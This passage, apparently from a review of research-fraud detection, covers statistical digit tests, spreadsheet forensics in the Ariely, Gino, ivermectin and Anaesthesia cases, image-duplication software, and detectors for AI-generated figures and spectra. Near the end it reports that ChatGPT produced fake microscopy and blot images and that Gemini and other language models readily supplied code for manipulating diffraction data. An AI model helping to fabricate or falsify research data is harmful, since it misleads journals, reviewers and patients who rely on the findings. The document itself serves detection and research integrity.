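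Pitt and Hill relied mainly on statistical evidence. They compared one researcher's notebooks with those of nine laboratory colleagues who had used the same equipment. The researcher had copied 5,155 cell counts from the display of an electronic counter. Each last digit should have occurred about 516 times, but 2 occurred 730 times and 4 only 335 times, for a chi-squared of 456. His colleagues' 2,942 counts gave 16.0, just under the threshold for significance. His last two digits were equal 12.3% of the time, against 9.9% for his colleagues, whereas someone who avoids repeats when inventing numbers would produce fewer equal pairs.

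The researchers counted colonies by eye in sets of three dishes. In 690 of his 1,343 sets, one count equalled the rounded average of the three, whereas chance would produce about 220 such sets. His colleagues had 109 in 572, close to the expected 108. Someone who wants a particular average can get it by writing it down as one count and placing the other two at equal distances above and below.

One supporting claim in the study conflicts with its own table. Pitt and Hill drew 314 of the researcher's counter digits at random 100,000 times and reported that every sample failed at the 0.00001 level. Failing at that level requires a chi-squared of at least about 39, but their table implies an average of about 36 for samples of that size. Most samples would still fail at the 5% level, so the main result stands.

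Hill had accused the researcher of fabrication years earlier, and no official body upheld the accusation. A university committee found insufficient evidence in 2001, and the Office of Research Integrity agreed. After a second complaint, the committee interviewed the researcher and concluded in 2003 that the statistics alone did not justify further investigation. Hill sued under a law against defrauding the government. In *United States Ex Rel. Hill v. University of Medicine & Dentistry* (2011), a federal appeals court upheld judgment for the defendants, holding that Hill had shown a scientific disagreement but not that anyone knowingly submitted false data. Pitt and Hill published their analysis in 2013.

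The counter readings are the hardest to explain innocently, since the colleagues copied from the same display and showed no such digit preferences. But the digits cannot establish how the numbers got into the notebook, and the court also had to consider what the defendants knew.

Digit tests have had mixed results in laboratory comparisons. *Detecting fabrication in large-scale molecular omics data* used genetic measurements from 100 real tumour samples and 50 fakes, which the researchers made by generating random numbers, resampling real values or using software that fills in missing data. A machine-learning program given the digit frequencies separated real from fake almost perfectly, but it had learned from samples already labelled real or fake, which investigators seldom have. In *Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools* (Hartgerink, Voelkel and colleagues, 2019), digit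 tests did no better than chance on invented psychology data.

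## Signs of tampering in raw data files

Digit tests ignore the order of the rows and which values belong to the same person. A spreadsheet records both, and behind the visible cells it also stores dates, account names and formulas that few users look at. Someone who alters the numbers may overlook all of this.

### Copied blocks and broken correlations

Copying is a quick way to enlarge a data set. *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020) describes how John Carlisle looks for copies. He has Excel colour the cells by value, so that a repeated stretch of data shows up as a repeated pattern of colours, and he plots each column's values in the order the authors supplied them. He also deletes the digits before the decimal point and examines the rest, which can expose a block that someone copied and then altered by adding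 or subtracting a whole number.

A repeated stretch of values is less surprising in a column with few possible values. Suppose a checker searches a file of 400 patients for any stretch of ten values that occurs twice. If the column has 50 equally likely values, as a blood test might, the chance of finding a repeat is less than one in a trillion. If the column records yes or no and both are equally common, about 75 pairs of matching stretches should occur by chance.

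Identical rows can also have ordinary causes. Someone may merge the same file twice, or enter a patient once for each visit. These mistakes usually produce exact copies of whole rows. Copies that differ in a few cells are harder to explain, although a clerk could produce them by duplicating a row as a template for the next patient and forgetting to overwrite some cells.

Checking correlations also requires raw data. Suppose five people are 150, 160, 170, 180 and 190 cm tall and weigh 52, 60, 68, 77 and 88 kg. The correlation between height and weight is almost 1. If the weights appear in the order 68, 88, 52, 77, 60 instead, their mean and standard deviation stay the same, but the correlation falls to −0.30. Someone who invents each column separately can easily produce a mismatch like this, as may have happened with the T-shirt prices in Dirk Smeesters's file. An honest researcher can also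 produce one by sorting one column without the others. A correlation can also be weak because the participants are very alike, as in a trial that admits only people within a narrow weight range.

### Car mileages in a study of honesty

In 2012 Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman reported that people are more honest when they sign a pledge at the top of a form than at the bottom. In one of their three experiments, a car insurer asked 13,488 customers for the odometer readings of up to four cars. Customers who signed at the top reported driving about 2,400 more miles (10.3%) since their previous reading than those who signed at the bottom.

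The data became public in 2020, when the authors and two colleagues published a paper reporting that the effect did not replicate. Anonymous researchers downloaded the file, found signs of fabrication, and described them with Data Colada in 2021.

*Fabrication in a study about honesty* (2024) uses the same file to show how a forensic statistician works, in three steps:

1. Check that the raw data are correct.
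2. Check that the researchers derived their analysis file from the raw data correctly.
3. Check that they chose and carried out suitable statistical tests.

The second and third steps revealed little. The calculated columns were correct, and the test suited the data. The groups differed by about 15,000 miles before the experiment began, which random assignment should have prevented, but adjusting for this changed the result only from 2,428 miles to 2,487. The article rates the analysis as less complete than ideal, which is not misconduct. A reviewer who only repeated the calculations would have approved the study.

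A statistician would ideally first compare the file with the insurer's own records. Without them, the statistician can only check whether the data are consistent and plausible. The miles driven were not plausible. For the first car, 1,313 customers had driven between 40,000 and 45,000 miles, 1,339 between 45,000 and 50,000, and none more than 50,000. Every distance from 0 to 50,000 was about equally common, whereas real drivers cluster around moderate distances. The other three cars showed the same pattern and the same average of about 25,000 miles, although people normally drive their main car most.

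A sharp limit can have an innocent cause, such as an instrument's maximum reading, a trial's entry criteria, or a researcher replacing extreme values with a cap. A cap would have left many cars at exactly 50,000 miles, but the highest value was 49,997 and occurred once. Data Colada also considered whether the insurer had removed customers who drove more than 50,000 miles. The paper mentioned no such exclusion, and the time between readings varied, so the rule would have dropped someone who drove 50,001 miles in three years and kept someone who drove 49,998 in one. Removing high values also would not have made the remaining ones evenly distributed.

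The earlier and later readings also differed in rounding. Many customers had given multiples of 100 or 1,000 in the earlier readings, but in the later ones 17,498 was as likely as 17,500, which is what a random number generator would produce. Some people copy the odometer exactly, but it is hard to believe that thousands of customers all stopped rounding.

For the first car, half of the earlier readings (6,744) were in the font Calibri and half in Cambria. Mixed fonts usually mean only that someone pasted data from two places, but here only the Calibri readings contained the rounded values, and the Cambria customers resembled the Calibri ones too closely. Each of the 22 Calibri customers with four cars had a Cambria "twin" whose mileage was higher by less than 1,000 miles for all four cars. Data Colada ran a million simulations, and none produced halves as similar as these.

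*Fabrication in a study about honesty* tested the idea more simply by sorting each half by mileage and pairing the readings in order. The Cambria reading was always higher, by an average of 501 miles, as one would expect if someone had copied the Calibri half and added a random number between 0 and 1,000 to each reading.

The article also suggests how someone could have created the difference between the groups. Subtracting 2,500 miles from half the records in one group, except where the result would be negative, and adding 2,500 in the other group in the same way produces roughly the published gap. But this would put about 7.5% of the first group's cars in the lowest 2,500 miles, instead of the 5% expected from an even spread, and the article reports that mileages were about as evenly spread within each group as overall. The method therefore remains a guess. The article does not rely on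 it, because it treats the even spread as sufficient evidence of fabrication and leaves questions of motive to the investigators.

The journal retracted the paper, and its editor-in-chief cited Data Colada's analysis. The blog said it could not tell from the data who had fabricated them. Ariely had told the blog that he was the only author in touch with the insurer, which left him, someone in his laboratory or someone at the company as the possible fabricator. The file's properties listed him as its creator, but they would also do so if he had only pasted the company's data into a new workbook. Ariely has denied fabricating the data, and said in 2024 that an investigation by his employer, Duke University, had found no evidence that he did.

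### Rows out of order

In *Data Falsificada (Part 1)* (2023), Data Colada argued that someone had also altered the data from another experiment in the same paper. The 101 participants solved puzzles for money and then claimed travel costs on a form. Those who signed the form at the top claimed $5.27 on average, compared with $9.62 for those who signed at the bottom. According to Data Colada, Francesca Gino was the only author involved in collecting and analysing these data.

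The spreadsheet was sorted by group and then by participant number, but eight rows did not fit this order. Two had the same participant number, 49, and identical demographic details, and the other six were out of sequence. All eight had values that were among the most extreme in their groups and supported the hypothesis.

Excel also kept evidence of the original row order. An Excel workbook is a bundle of smaller files, and one of them, calcChain, lists the order in which Excel calculates the formulas. If someone enters a column of formulas from top to bottom and then moves the seventh row to the bottom, Excel still calculates that row between the sixth and the eighth, so the list can show where the row used to be.

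Participant 7 was in row 70, among the people who signed at the bottom. In calcChain, that row's formulas came between those of rows 3 and 4, which belonged to participants 3 and 10 in the control group. This suggests that someone moved participant 7 from the control group to the group that signed at the bottom.

A researcher might move a row for a good reason, such as correcting a wrongly recorded group. The blog's main argument against this explanation is that the misplaced rows favoured the hypothesis so strongly. However, one row had apparently moved within its own group, which could not affect the result, and the bloggers admitted that they could not explain every odd pattern in calcChain.

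Original records are better evidence than a posted file alone, and Harvard had them. The Harvard Crimson reported that when the university asked journals to retract Gino's papers, it cited discrepancies between the posted data and the data collected by research assistants or Qualtrics, an online survey program. According to Data Colada, Harvard's investigation report listed 104 rows of altered ratings for one study. One participant's original ratings were 3, 4, 5, 4, 4, 5 and 4, but the posted file had 1, 2, 3, 2, 2, 3 and 1. Researchers often clean data by removing test entries or recoding a scale, but recoding normally changes every row by the same rule.

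### The disputed file and the lawsuit

Harvard found that Gino had committed research misconduct, put her on leave for two years and revoked her tenure in 2025. Gino denies the allegations and sued the university in 2023.

That October, Gino wrote on her website that she had found the correct data set for the puzzle experiment and that it matched the published results. Harvard says she fabricated the file. *Metadata Falsificada* (Simonsohn, 2026) summarises a report on the file by Harvard's forensic expert. Simonsohn is not neutral, because Gino also sued him and his two fellow bloggers.

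Excel stores the time of the last save inside the workbook, which in this case was 23 September 2023. The date in the Mac's file catalogue was 17 July 2010. Saving updates both dates, so the catalogue date should not be older than the Excel date. The expert concluded that someone had manually set the catalogue date back. The Excel date alone would not be suspicious, since anyone who finds an old file may open it and save it again.

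The laptop's log also showed that someone copied the file from a USB drive on 23 September 2023, replacing another file of the same name. A 2021 disk image of the laptop contained the earlier file, which had different contents.

In a sworn statement, Gino called the allegations "false and unfounded". She said that neither she nor anyone acting for her had created a backdated file, and that she had found a genuine file among materials stored in her former office. Poets&Quants (2025) reported that Harvard's counterclaim for defamation alleges the file was meant to suggest that a research assistant had sent her altered data. Simonsohn writes that the assistant's version had 98 participants and none of the anomalies. Gino saved that version on a Saturday evening in July 2010 and emailed her co-authors results for 101 participants less than 22 hours later.

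In November 2026 a federal judge ruled for Harvard on all eight of Gino's claims. Chavez (2026) reports in *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial* that the judge found the university had substantial evidence for its decision but stressed that he was not deciding whether she had committed misconduct.

Gino has asked the court to reconsider her breach of contract claim. Chavez and Devine Guzmán (2026), in *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*, report her argument that three of the four papers were older than Harvard's six-year limit for allegations. She says the finding on the fourth relied on a timeline of computer files that both sides' forensic experts disputed. At the end of November, the court had not entered a final judgment, and Harvard's counterclaim and its request for sanctions over alleged destruction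 of evidence were still pending.

### Cloned patients in an ivermectin trial

In November 2020, Ahmed Elgazzar of Benha University in Egypt and five colleagues posted a preprint reporting that ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, greatly reduced deaths from Covid-19. Their trial, with 600 participants, was the largest of the drug for Covid-19 at the time. The preprint linked to the data file, which was on a paid site and needed a password. Jack Lawrence, a medical student, paid for access and guessed the password, 1234.

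Lawrence sent the file to Nicholas Brown, one of the inventors of GRIM. In *Some problems in the dataset of a large study of Ivermectin*, Brown (2021) reports that a block of 18 severely ill patients who did not receive the drug appeared three times in a row, with the same symptoms, dates and almost all the same blood results. The copies also repeated the misspelling "coguh". Two more copied blocks in this group added 24 patients, and 19 patients in another group were also copies. That makes at least 79 cloned records, the number Brown gave The Guardian, according to Medical Brief.

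Brown thought the small differences between copies ruled out accidental duplication. The patients' initials, for example, often differed by one letter. In Grftr News' *Why Was a Major Study on Ivermectin for COVID-19 Just Retracted?*, Lawrence describes four men aged 51 with the initials NME, NEM, NES and NES. All four had the same haemoglobin level, tested positive on 22 May and died on 29 May. Duplicates made up about half the recorded deaths.

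Other oddities have plausible innocent causes. The file's creation date was 2006, probably because someone had cleared an old spreadsheet and reused it. Excel recognised only the dates in which both the day and the month were below 13, which Brown attributes to the typist putting the day first while Excel expected the month. One patient's discharge was recorded as 31 June, which does not exist but could be a typing error. Lawrence thought the ages in the file contradicted the paper's stated range of 18 to 80, but he later learned that earlier versions had correctly said 14 to 80.

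Dates before the official start of the trial are more serious. The researchers said the trial began on 8 June 2020, but almost half of the deaths occurred before then. Researchers could produce this pattern without fabricating data by including earlier patients from hospital records, but the study would then not be the randomised trial they described.

The file's death counts also differed from the paper's. The paper reported four deaths among mild and moderate cases on standard treatment, but the file listed none. Among severe cases on ivermectin, the paper reported two deaths and the file listed four. Grftr News considered it possible that the authors had uploaded the wrong file, perhaps one made for training or testing. But the authors had described it as the study's master sheet, and six of the paper's eight figures for shortest and longest hospital stays matched it.

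The preprint site Research Square withdrew the paper on 14 July 2021, citing "ethical concerns". Egyptian media reported that the minister of higher education had ordered a review. The authors did not answer Lawrence's questions before he published, but Elgazzar later defended the paper and said the site had withdrawn it without asking him.

A published meta-analysis, which pools the results of many trials, had included this trial. Retraction Watch's *Ivermectin meta-analysis to be retracted, revised, say authors* (2021) reported a plan to retract the meta-analysis and submit a version without the trial. Gideon Meyerowitz-Katz recalculated two meta-analyses without the trial and found no discernible effect of ivermectin on severe disease.

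### Spreadsheets submitted to *Anaesthesia*

These cases were found because someone was already suspicious or happened to look. Carlisle, an editor of *Anaesthesia*, looked more broadly, assessing 526 randomised trials submitted to the journal between February 2017 and March 2020. He had spreadsheets of individual patient data for 153 of them.

He counted data as "false" if he found duplicated rows or columns, impossible values, incorrect calculations, or figures and tables copied from published work. He called a trial a "zombie" if he thought its false data were bad enough that a journal would have retracted it after publication. The last two rows of the table are added up from his figures for only the five countries that submitted the most trials: China, South Korea, India, Japan and Egypt.

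| Trials | Number | False data | "Zombie" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, without spreadsheets | 373 | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) |
| All, with spreadsheets | 153 | 67 (44%) | 40 (26%) |
| Five countries, before March 2019, without spreadsheets | 166 | 5 (3%) | 3 (2%) |
| Five countries, after March 2019, with spreadsheets | 99 | 43 (43%) | 31 (31%) |

The 2% and 44% that Hunter and colleagues cite come from different kinds of trials, because the journal did not choose at random which authors to ask for spreadsheets. Until March 2019 it requested them only for suspicious trials, 16 in all. After that it routinely asked authors from seven countries that submitted many papers, and authors whose trials it had provisionally accepted. The five-country figures mostly avoid this problem because they compare the same countries before and after routine requests began. The gap there is just as wide, so the choice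 of countries is unlikely to explain it. The 44% is still not an estimate for trials in general, because the spreadsheets came mostly from the seven countries.

Without a spreadsheet, Carlisle could catch only obvious cases. One trial reported 32 percentages that all corresponded to even numbers of patients, which would happen by chance about once in four billion trials. In another, 21 of the 23 reported p-values were wrong. The Carlisle method would have missed most of the 73 trials with false data, because 61 of them had baseline tables that were not especially unusual (p-values above 0.01).

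Carlisle made the judgments alone, which he calls the most important problem with his paper. He knew who the authors were, and he trusted a trial less if they had submitted a bad one before. He asks whether this made him harsher on papers from China and Egypt. The journal struggled to get universities to investigate, so outside confirmation was rare. In one case the authors admitted that an uncredited medical student had made up data.

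The label "false" did not always mean that data were fabricated. *Anaesthesia* published two of the trials after their authors had corrected what the editors considered minor, unintentional errors. In *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024) re-examined the records of 209 trials from the later part of the audit. The journal had raised concerns about 62 of them. The problems in 27 of these tended to have plausible benign explanations. The other 35 were the "zombies", and the journal had individual data for all of them. The re-examination was not an independent check, because the researchers used the journal's original verdicts and did not have the spreadsheets.

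Later writers sometimes describe all of Carlisle's zombie trials as fabricated, although incompetent authors could also have produced them. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* (Mo, Arora and colleagues, 2026), for example, reports that 26% of the trials with individual data contained "fabricated data", but 26% is Carlisle's figure for zombies.

Carlisle's figures may also be too low, because he sometimes found false data only on a second or third look. *Anaesthesia* published one trial in March 2019 before he had seen its spreadsheet, which had 536 rows and 91 columns. He found the copied segments only when he sorted the rows by age, height and weight, and spent more than 24 hours on that file.

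## Duplicated, altered and AI-generated images

Copied data can also appear in photographs, and readers can look for these copies without a spreadsheet of the data because journals print the images. In biology and medicine, a picture of cells, a tissue sample or a western blot is often the main evidence for a result. If the same picture appears twice, labelled as two different experiments, at least one label is wrong.

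### Three kinds of duplication

*The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications* (Bik, Casadevall and Fang, 2016) divides such images into three categories:

1. Simple duplication: the same image appears twice and supposedly shows different experiments. A common example is the loading control, a band of some protein that cells contain in fairly constant amounts, which shows that every lane of a blot received the same amount of material.
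2. Duplication with repositioning: two images overlap, but someone has shifted, rotated or flipped one of them.
3. Duplication with alteration: someone has copied part of an image, for example by pasting a band into another lane or stamping the same group of cells in several places.

Simple duplications are the most likely to be honest mistakes, because a researcher with hundreds of similar files can easily insert the wrong one. Bik and her colleagues consider the other two categories somewhat more likely to result from misconduct, since they take conscious effort. A shifted overlap can still be accidental if someone photographs neighbouring areas of one slide and later mixes up the files, but pasting a band into another lane by accident is much harder.

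Elisabeth Bik, a microbiologist, screened 20,621 papers by eye. They came from 40 journals, dated from 1995 to 2014 and contained the term "Western blot". Her only software tool was the colour adjustment in an ordinary image viewer. Casadevall and Fang then examined her candidates independently, and the three counted a paper only if they all agreed, which they did 90.4% of the time. They counted 782 papers, or 3.8%, and listed each under its highest category:

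| Category | Papers | Share of the 782 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple duplication | 230 | 29% |
| With repositioning | 356 | 46% |
| With alteration | 196 | 25% |

Requiring agreement kept false positives low, but nobody knows how many duplications Bik overlooked. She also compared images only within each paper, so she could not find images that authors had reused from earlier papers.

The result depends heavily on what counts as an inappropriate duplication. Bik and her colleagues did not count a loading control that appeared in several figures from the same experiment. They also did not count visible cuts between lanes or retouched backgrounds, which some journals forbid. Oksvold had reported duplications in 24.2% of 120 papers from three cancer journals, but many of those images represented identical experiments. Bik and her colleagues found problems in 6.8% of the 427 papers they screened from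 the same journals.

The rate also varied between journals, from 0.3% at the *Journal of Cell Biology*, which inspected images before publication, to 12.4% at the *International Journal of Oncology*. The team then checked 2,425 other papers by researchers listed first or last on 559 problematic ones and found duplications in 11.1%, almost three times the overall rate. Careless filing and deliberate copying can both be habits, so the pattern fits either explanation.

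### How software finds copies

A paper with 60 image panels has 1,770 possible pairs of panels. Each pair could match in eight orientations (four rotations, each with or without mirroring). That makes 14,160 comparisons, not counting shifts or partial overlaps, so software is better suited to the task than people are.

The two best-known programs, Imagetwin and Proofig, are commercial and their code is private, but this kind of matching generally takes four steps.

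First, the program extracts the figures from the PDF and splits them into panels. If it didn't split them, it would treat a figure with six photographs as one image and could miss that two of the photographs are the same.

Next, it describes each panel in a form that changes little when the image is edited. The simplest way to compare two images is to subtract one from the other, pixel by pixel, and see whether anything remains. Koppers, Wormer and Ickstadt (2016) tried this, among other simple methods, in *Towards a Systematic Screening Tool for Quality Assurance and Semiautomatic Fraud Detection*. Subtraction misses a copy if someone has changed its contrast or rotated it.

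A program can avoid the contrast problem by rescaling small patches. Suppose four neighbouring pixels have brightness values of 10, 20, 40 and 30, and someone increases the contrast so that they become 35, 55, 95 and 75. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives −1.16, −0.39, 1.16 and 0.39 for both patches. The program can handle rotation by measuring directions relative to the one in which the patch brightens fastest, because that direction turns with the image. It can handle flips by also describing the mirror image.

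In the third step, the program compares the descriptions of distinctive points, such as the corner of an oddly shaped cell, across all the panels in the paper. One matching point means little because many cells look alike, but thirty points that all match after the same shift and rotation are strong evidence of a copy. According to The Publication Plan's *Image duplication in scientific papers* (2024), Imagetwin also checks an image's description, which its developers liken to a fingerprint, against a database of published images within seconds. By late 2024 the database held about 75 million images. Around the same time, Gerhard noted in *Detection or Deception* that Proofig did not compare images with published ones behind paywalls.

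Finally, a person looks at the matches. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) describes its procedure in *ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy* (Chaturvedi, Hibbard and colleagues, 2025). An image specialist inspects everything that Imagetwin flags, then overlays the two images in Photoshop and subtracts one from the other, which turns identical areas completely black. The society's ethics staff contact the authors only if the match passes all three checks.

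Software has difficulty detecting some copies. A band on a blot is a smooth dark smudge with few distinctive points, so genuine bands can resemble one another and a pasted band can escape notice. During the ASM trial, Imagetwin could not check graphs or line drawings, although Proofig's *Image Duplication Detection* now lists graphs and charts among the visuals Proofig covers. No program can match two photographs of different areas of the same tissue sample, even if the paper presents them as coming from two different animals, because the photographs have no pixels in common.

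### Software against human screeners

In *Use of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Tool for Detecting Image Duplication*, Evanko reports that five editors at the American Association for Cancer Research searched 27 manuscripts for duplicated images by eye, then again with the program Proofig. They found 5 duplications in 3 manuscripts by eye, taking 8 minutes per manuscript. They found 11 duplications in 8 manuscripts with Proofig, taking 4.4 minutes per manuscript. The editors already knew the manuscripts by the second search, which may explain part of the improvement.

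The association also used Proofig on 1,367 manuscripts that were close to acceptance, and editors sent the authors 207 queries. The authors described 131 of the duplications as unintentional and 58 as deliberate reuse for presentation. In five cases they had no explanation or said they were still investigating, and those manuscripts did not appear in the journals. Twelve queries, or 6%, were false alarms. Proofig's rate of false alarms was probably higher, because the editors had already discarded matches that looked wrong to them.

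For *A Quantitative Study of Inappropriate Image Duplication in the Journal Toxicology Reports* (2023), Sholto David, who searches published papers for image problems, screened 715 papers by eye and then with the program Imagetwin. He found inappropriate duplications in 115 papers (16%), 41 of which he had missed by eye. This suggests that Bik's 3.8% is also too low. Rittman, Tatarian and Gabrielson, in *PREreview of A Quantitative Study of Inappropriate Image Duplication*, object that the same person searched by eye and reviewed the software's matches, and they ask for more discussion of false positives.

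The software also misses copies. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* (Aquarius, van de Voort and colleagues, 2025) checked 608 papers on brain injury after a type of stroke, using both Imagetwin and visual inspection, and found some of the problematic papers only by eye. Imagetwin's results also depended on the file. A scan of the whole PDF sometimes missed a copy that a scan of a single high-resolution figure detected, and sometimes the reverse happened.

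Imagetwin's great advantage in that study was its database, because 133 papers had an image that overlapped with one in a different paper, and few people could find such overlaps from memory. The team followed up 250 suspicious papers and cleared seven after hearing from authors or editors or looking more closely. That left 243 papers (40%) with problems, nearly all of them with images. The rate for biology as a whole is surely lower, because the team began counting only after it had noticed copied images and an implausible number of successful treatments.

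ASM's trial of Imagetwin covered 2,627 accepted manuscripts over a year. Staff confirmed duplications in 248, and the society withdrew acceptance of six manuscripts whose authors could not explain the problem or supply the original data. Most causes were innocent, such as placeholder images that authors forgot to replace, mislabelled folders and control images reused on purpose.

Among the manuscripts the society screened, the duplication rate is 9.4%. Chaturvedi and colleagues report 3.9% by dividing 248 by all 6,416 accepted manuscripts, including those the society did not screen, and conclude that the rate has not risen since Bik's survey. The 9.4% rate does not prove an increase, because Imagetwin finds copies that people miss and the society counted some reused controls that Bik would have excluded.

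In each of these tests the software found copies that people had missed, usually in less time. It is less clear how many false matches people had to discard. *Publishers Should Be Transparent About the Capabilities and Limitations of Software* (2023), a guest post on the publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen, called for more openness about this kind of limitation. Without such figures, an editor cannot tell how much a match means before someone has checked it, or how reassuring a clean scan should be.

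### Images without an original

All these searches look for a second copy of an image, but an image generator produces new pixels each time, so neither the rest of the paper nor a database of 75 million images contains a match. Mike Rossner, an image integrity consultant, told Chemistry World that tools like Photoshop tend to leave stray straight lines and duplications, which AI-generated images lack. Mo and colleagues list new AI-generated images as a blind spot of Imagetwin and Proofig.

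Nadiia Davydiuk, a doctoral researcher in Dresden, used ChatGPT to make electron microscope images of materials that do not exist. Her group leader, Quinn Besford, and his colleague Matthew Faria could not tell the images from real ones. The team then showed 250 scientists pairs of real and generated microscopy images and asked which was which. Reeves-McLaren (2026), in *Raw Data as the Verification Layer*, gives the experts' accuracy as 40–51%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

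The survey used only six pairs, so the result applies to a few convincing fakes, not to everything an image generator produces. But someone trying to deceive a journal can also pick the best attempt, and the whole set took less than an hour to make.

Other researchers have found much the same with biomedical images. *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes* (Luo, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes using OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 to alter 52 published images of western blots and of tumours grown in animals, so that each experiment appeared to have a different result. Altering real images in this way is falsification rather than fabrication, and it used to require skill with editing software. Each image took an average of five to ten attempts, and the team discarded the failures.

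Luo and colleagues then showed the 104 images to 24 researchers with doctorates who regularly review manuscripts. The reviewers identified 38.5% of the fakes but also called 38.5% of the genuine images fake, so on average they could not tell the two apart. The study covered only two kinds of picture from 16 papers, and the reviewers had no training in spotting generated images, though most peer reviewers have none either.

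Western blots may be especially easy to imitate because they contain so little detail. In *GAN-Blot*, Shao, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a generator of blot images to give forensic researchers difficult test cases. Its images fooled blot experts 81.3% of the time and image-processing specialists without that expertise 88.2% of the time.

### Detectors for generated images

If there is no copy to find, a detector can look for traces of the image generator, such as unusual textures or regular patterns too faint to see. Developers train most detectors on large collections of real and generated pictures, typically of faces, landscapes and everyday objects, which look quite different from scientific images.

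Gosselin (2025), in *AI detectors are poor western blot classifiers*, tried three free online detectors on 48 blots made with ChatGPT and 48 genuine ones published before such tools existed:

| Detector | Generated blots flagged, of 48 | Genuine blots flagged, of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Is It AI? | 46 | 22 |
| Illuminarty | 34 | 28 |
| Hive Moderation | 9 | 6 |

The detector Is It AI? caught nearly all the fake blots but also flagged almost half the genuine ones. Another detector, Hive Moderation, raised few false alarms but missed most of the fakes. Shrinking the images made the detectors miss more fakes, which matters because journals often print blots small.

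Luo and colleagues tested two of the same detectors on newer fakes and added a third, AI or Not. They measured how often each detector gave a randomly chosen fake a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine image. AI or Not did so 79% of the time, Is It AI 73% and Illuminarty 49%, while guessing would give 50%. Even AI or Not would make too many errors for an editor to act on its result alone.

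The largest test so far covers charts and diagrams as well as photographs. For *SciFigDetect*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 72,965 real figures from papers and used Google's Nano Banana Pro and OpenAI's GPT-image-1.5 to generate 150,807 imitations. They tested nine published detectors on the figures without further training. The detectors recognised between 0.2% and 15% of the generated figures and mostly classified everything as real.

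Training the detectors on scientific figures helped a great deal, but only with figures from the generators used in training. Averaged over the nine detectors, those trained on Nano Banana figures caught 83.3% of other Nano Banana figures and 48.7% of OpenAI's. Those trained on OpenAI's figures caught 87.5% of OpenAI's and 26.1% of Nano Banana's. A journal's detector will therefore tend to perform worse on figures from newly released image models.

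Compression also made detection less accurate. The best detector, trained on both generators, averaged 95.6% accuracy on clean images but fell to 71.6% after very light JPEG compression, such as saving a file at high quality. Compression discards the fine detail that detectors rely on, and published images have usually been compressed at least once. A journal that asks for uncompressed originals at submission therefore has a better chance of detecting generated images than a reader will have later.

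Proofig and Imagetwin now also check for AI-generated images. Proofig advertises that it catches 95.41% of AI-generated microscopy images and wrongly flags 0.0093% of real ones. Outside tests have been less favourable. Shao and colleagues report that neither program reliably distinguished their synthetic blots from authentic ones. When Rossner ran Proofig on the article by Besford and Faria's team, it caught none of the generated photographs.

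Proofig's founder, Dror Kolodkin-Gal, ran the same article through the program, which flagged one figure. He told Chemistry World that the company tunes it for very few false alarms, to protect authors from unfair accusations and editors from overload, and that some generated images may slip through as a result. That is a reasonable choice for a program that screens thousands of honest authors, but it makes a clean result weak evidence that an image is real. The advertised number may well be accurate for the company's own test images, but Hu and colleagues' results show that such a number can be badly wrong for images from a different generator.

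Bik, who uses both programs to search for copies, similarly said in Times Higher Education's *New tools help detect fraudulent images in scientific papers* (2026) that they often miss AI-generated images or flag them with low confidence. She said they also sometimes flag low-contrast images from older papers, which are probably genuine.

Even a perfect detector would not show whether a researcher had cheated. The computer scientist Jinjin Gu noted in the same article that a real photograph may have been cleaned up or sharpened with AI, or that AI may have generated only a small part of it. A diagram openly made with AI is usually harmless, and a photograph can be misleading without any use of AI. Gu recommends using detectors to choose cases for closer examination, never as the only basis for an accusation.

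### Repeated noise in spectra

Chemists face the same problems with spectra. A spectrum is a line plot of the signal a sample gives at each wavelength, frequency or energy, and the positions of its peaks help identify the substance. Someone can copy part of a spectrum as they can with a photograph. *Misconduct in Biomedical Research* (Bik, 2022) includes a nuclear magnetic resonance spectrum among its examples of duplication with alteration, taken from a 2020 paper that *Scientific Reports* retracted in 2021.

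The best place to look for copying in a spectrum is the noise, the small random wobble along the line. Two spectra of the same substance should have the same peaks, but their noise should differ, even if both come from one sample. If the same stretch of noise appears twice, a person or program has probably reused it.

To look for copied noise in a spectrum of 2,000 points, a checker can subtract the smooth curve and compare every stretch of 100 points with every other stretch that does not overlap it, which makes about 1.6 million pairs. If the noise at each point is independent of its neighbours, the correlation between two stretches is typically within 0.1 of zero, and the chance that any pair exceeds 0.6 is well below one in a thousand. A copied stretch has a correlation of 1 with the original, even if it has been rescaled or shifted up or down. Smoothing software and regular electrical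 interference can make genuine noise repeat more than this calculation assumes, so the checker should run the same search on other spectra from the same instrument.

Until recently, fabricators spent hours assembling false spectra from pieces of real ones in graphics software. Schneider (2026), who runs the research integrity blog For Better Science, writes in the post *How AI will end science fraud* that AI tools can now generate convincing spectra, and even the raw data behind them, from scratch. The post credits this observation to Dayo Maor, a pseudonymous research sleuth. It adds that people can also train AI to find tiny duplicated stretches in spectra that otherwise look genuine.

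Schneider does not measure how often either possibility occurs, but Reeves-McLaren's experience supports the first. Within minutes, he obtained reusable code for manipulating X-ray diffraction data from Google's Gemini and other language models, which raised no ethical objection. The same code could smooth the curves that show how a battery ages.

A search for repeated noise can expose spectra that people assembled by hand, including those in papers published decades ago, but not spectra for which a program generated fresh random noise. Imagetwin likewise cannot match a photograph that has no original. AI-assisted searches are therefore likely to uncover many old cases while new fabrications become harder to find. Reeves-McLaren wants journals to require the original instrument files, which are harder to invent than a curve.

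## How often a flagged result is really fabrication

Every test in the previous sections sometimes flags genuine data, a mistake called a false positive. The chance that a flagged result is fabricated therefore depends partly on the test and partly on how common fabrication is among the papers checked.

### Sixty-one flags

Suppose a checker tests 1,000 papers, 20 of which contain fabricated data. The test catches 60% of those 20 and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

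| Papers | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Genuine | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| All | 61 | 939 | 1,000 |

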